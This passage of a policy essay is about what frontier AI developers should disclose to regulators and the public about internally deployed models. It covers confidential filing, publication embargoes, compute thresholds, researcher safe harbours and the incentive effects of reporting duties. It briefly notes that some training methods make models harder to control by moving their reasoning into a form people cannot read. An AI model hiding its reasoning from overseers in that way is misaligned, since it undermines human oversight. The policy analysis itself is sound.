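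Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that the laws require reports on internal use without saying which facts to include. They suggest questions about models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, and they give priority to four:

- What worrying behaviour does the company monitor, and how does it plan to respond?
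- How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of the public ones?
- What safeguards do the internal models have?
- What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The questions cover any model that does sensitive work, such as AI research or producing training data, even if customers can also buy it. This matters because a model on sale may have much more freedom inside the company than outside it. Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of a model changed significantly.

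Some answers would help rivals. If a company revealed what share of its computation went to internal models, competitors might learn of a new training run or feel pressure to speed up their own research. Charnock and colleagues propose giving the public a summary and giving regulators and evaluators the details. They acknowledge that nobody can verify such a report without access to the models, but think companies have little incentive to mislead because the reports leave a written record. That seems optimistic, since a false record endangers a company only if someone else has evidence that it is false.

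Even complete answers would reveal little about capabilities research, because a lab could describe every safeguard around an internal model without mentioning the method that made the model powerful. Regulators often don't need to know the method to judge the risk, except when it makes a model harder to control, for example by moving its reasoning into a form that people can't read.

### Changing what disclosure costs

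All three laws use confidential filing because it removes most of what a company would lose to its rivals by disclosing. Companies still fear that the regulator may punish them for what they admit. The public also has to trust that officials understand the reports and will act on them. A company can give officials a franker account than it gives the public, just as Anthropic told METR more than it told the public about how much AI was speeding up its research. An office that held several companies' secrets would also attract spies.

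Delaying publication reduces the income a lab loses by publishing, and the public still gets the research eventually. If a method earns a lab an extra $100 million a month until rivals discover it ten months later, waiting eight months to publish cuts the lab's loss from $1 billion to $200 million. Google DeepMind's reported six-month embargo suggests that at least one company considers such delays workable. But a warning about a dangerous model is of little use after the company has replaced the model. A sensible rule would let companies delay publishing their methods but require them to report dangers immediately.

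If a law puts the same duty on every competitor, no company falls behind by being the only one to disclose. If sharing a method lowers a lab's payoff by 2 and raises its rival's by 5, as in the repeated game, a rule that makes both share leaves each better off by 3, and neither has to trust the other. A leader with much more to share than it receives would still lose, and it would have less reason to look for new methods if it had to share those too. No single government can impose the duty on every rival, so American companies can fairly object to publishing methods that Chinese competitors could use without disclosing anything in return.

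The legal definition of a frontier model can also exclude some of the best models. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but Anthropic's chief architect said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less. If the law counts computation the same way the architect did, the company may not have to publish a report on some models that advanced the frontier. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. This lower threshold covers more of the best models, but as training methods improve, such models will gradually be able to fall below it too.

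Eight of the 16 companies that Wang and colleagues scored got no points for encouraging outsiders to report flaws. Researchers who look for flaws without permission risk a lawsuit or the loss of their accounts. A safe harbour, a rule that protects researchers who act in good faith, would remove much of that risk. Attackers might then claim to be researchers, so the rule would need clear limits on what people may do and how they report flaws. Companies might also want legal protection for evaluators' reports, since a plaintiff can use a frank assessment in court. This protection would make companies more willing to invite evaluators but could deprive injured people of evidence.

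A government could encourage disclosure by refusing to buy models from companies that don't publish certain reports or admit evaluators. The contracts could make up for what a company loses by disclosing. These purchasing conditions work only on companies that want to sell to the government. They also favour large firms that can handle the paperwork, and officials could use them to punish a company for its politics. An agency that badly wants a particular model may waive them.

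Any duty to report bad news also gives a company a reason not to look for it. Charnock and colleagues warn that pressure to publish could discourage companies from examining their own practices too closely. Suppose a safety test costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of finding a serious flaw. Finding the flaw early saves the company $30 million. Reporting it publicly costs $50 million in lost sales and lawsuits, while reporting it confidentially costs $10 million.

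| Rule | Company's expected gain from running the test |
|---|---|
| No duty to report | 0.2 × 30 − 1 = $5 million |
| Public report | 0.2 × (30 − 50) − 1 = −$5 million |
| Confidential report | 0.2 × (30 − 10) − 1 = $3 million |

With these numbers, a company that had to publish the result would not run the test, and the public would know less than before. Reporting confidentially to officials avoids this, but only because reporting a flaw harms the company less than the flaw itself would. If the regulator imposed heavy fines for the flaws it learned about, companies would again have a reason not to test.

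Lawmakers could instead make the test compulsory and penalise a company for skipping it, whatever the result would have been. The company could still run the test half-heartedly, for example by giving the model too little time or the wrong tools. Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits, and an auditor who could see the test records might notice this.
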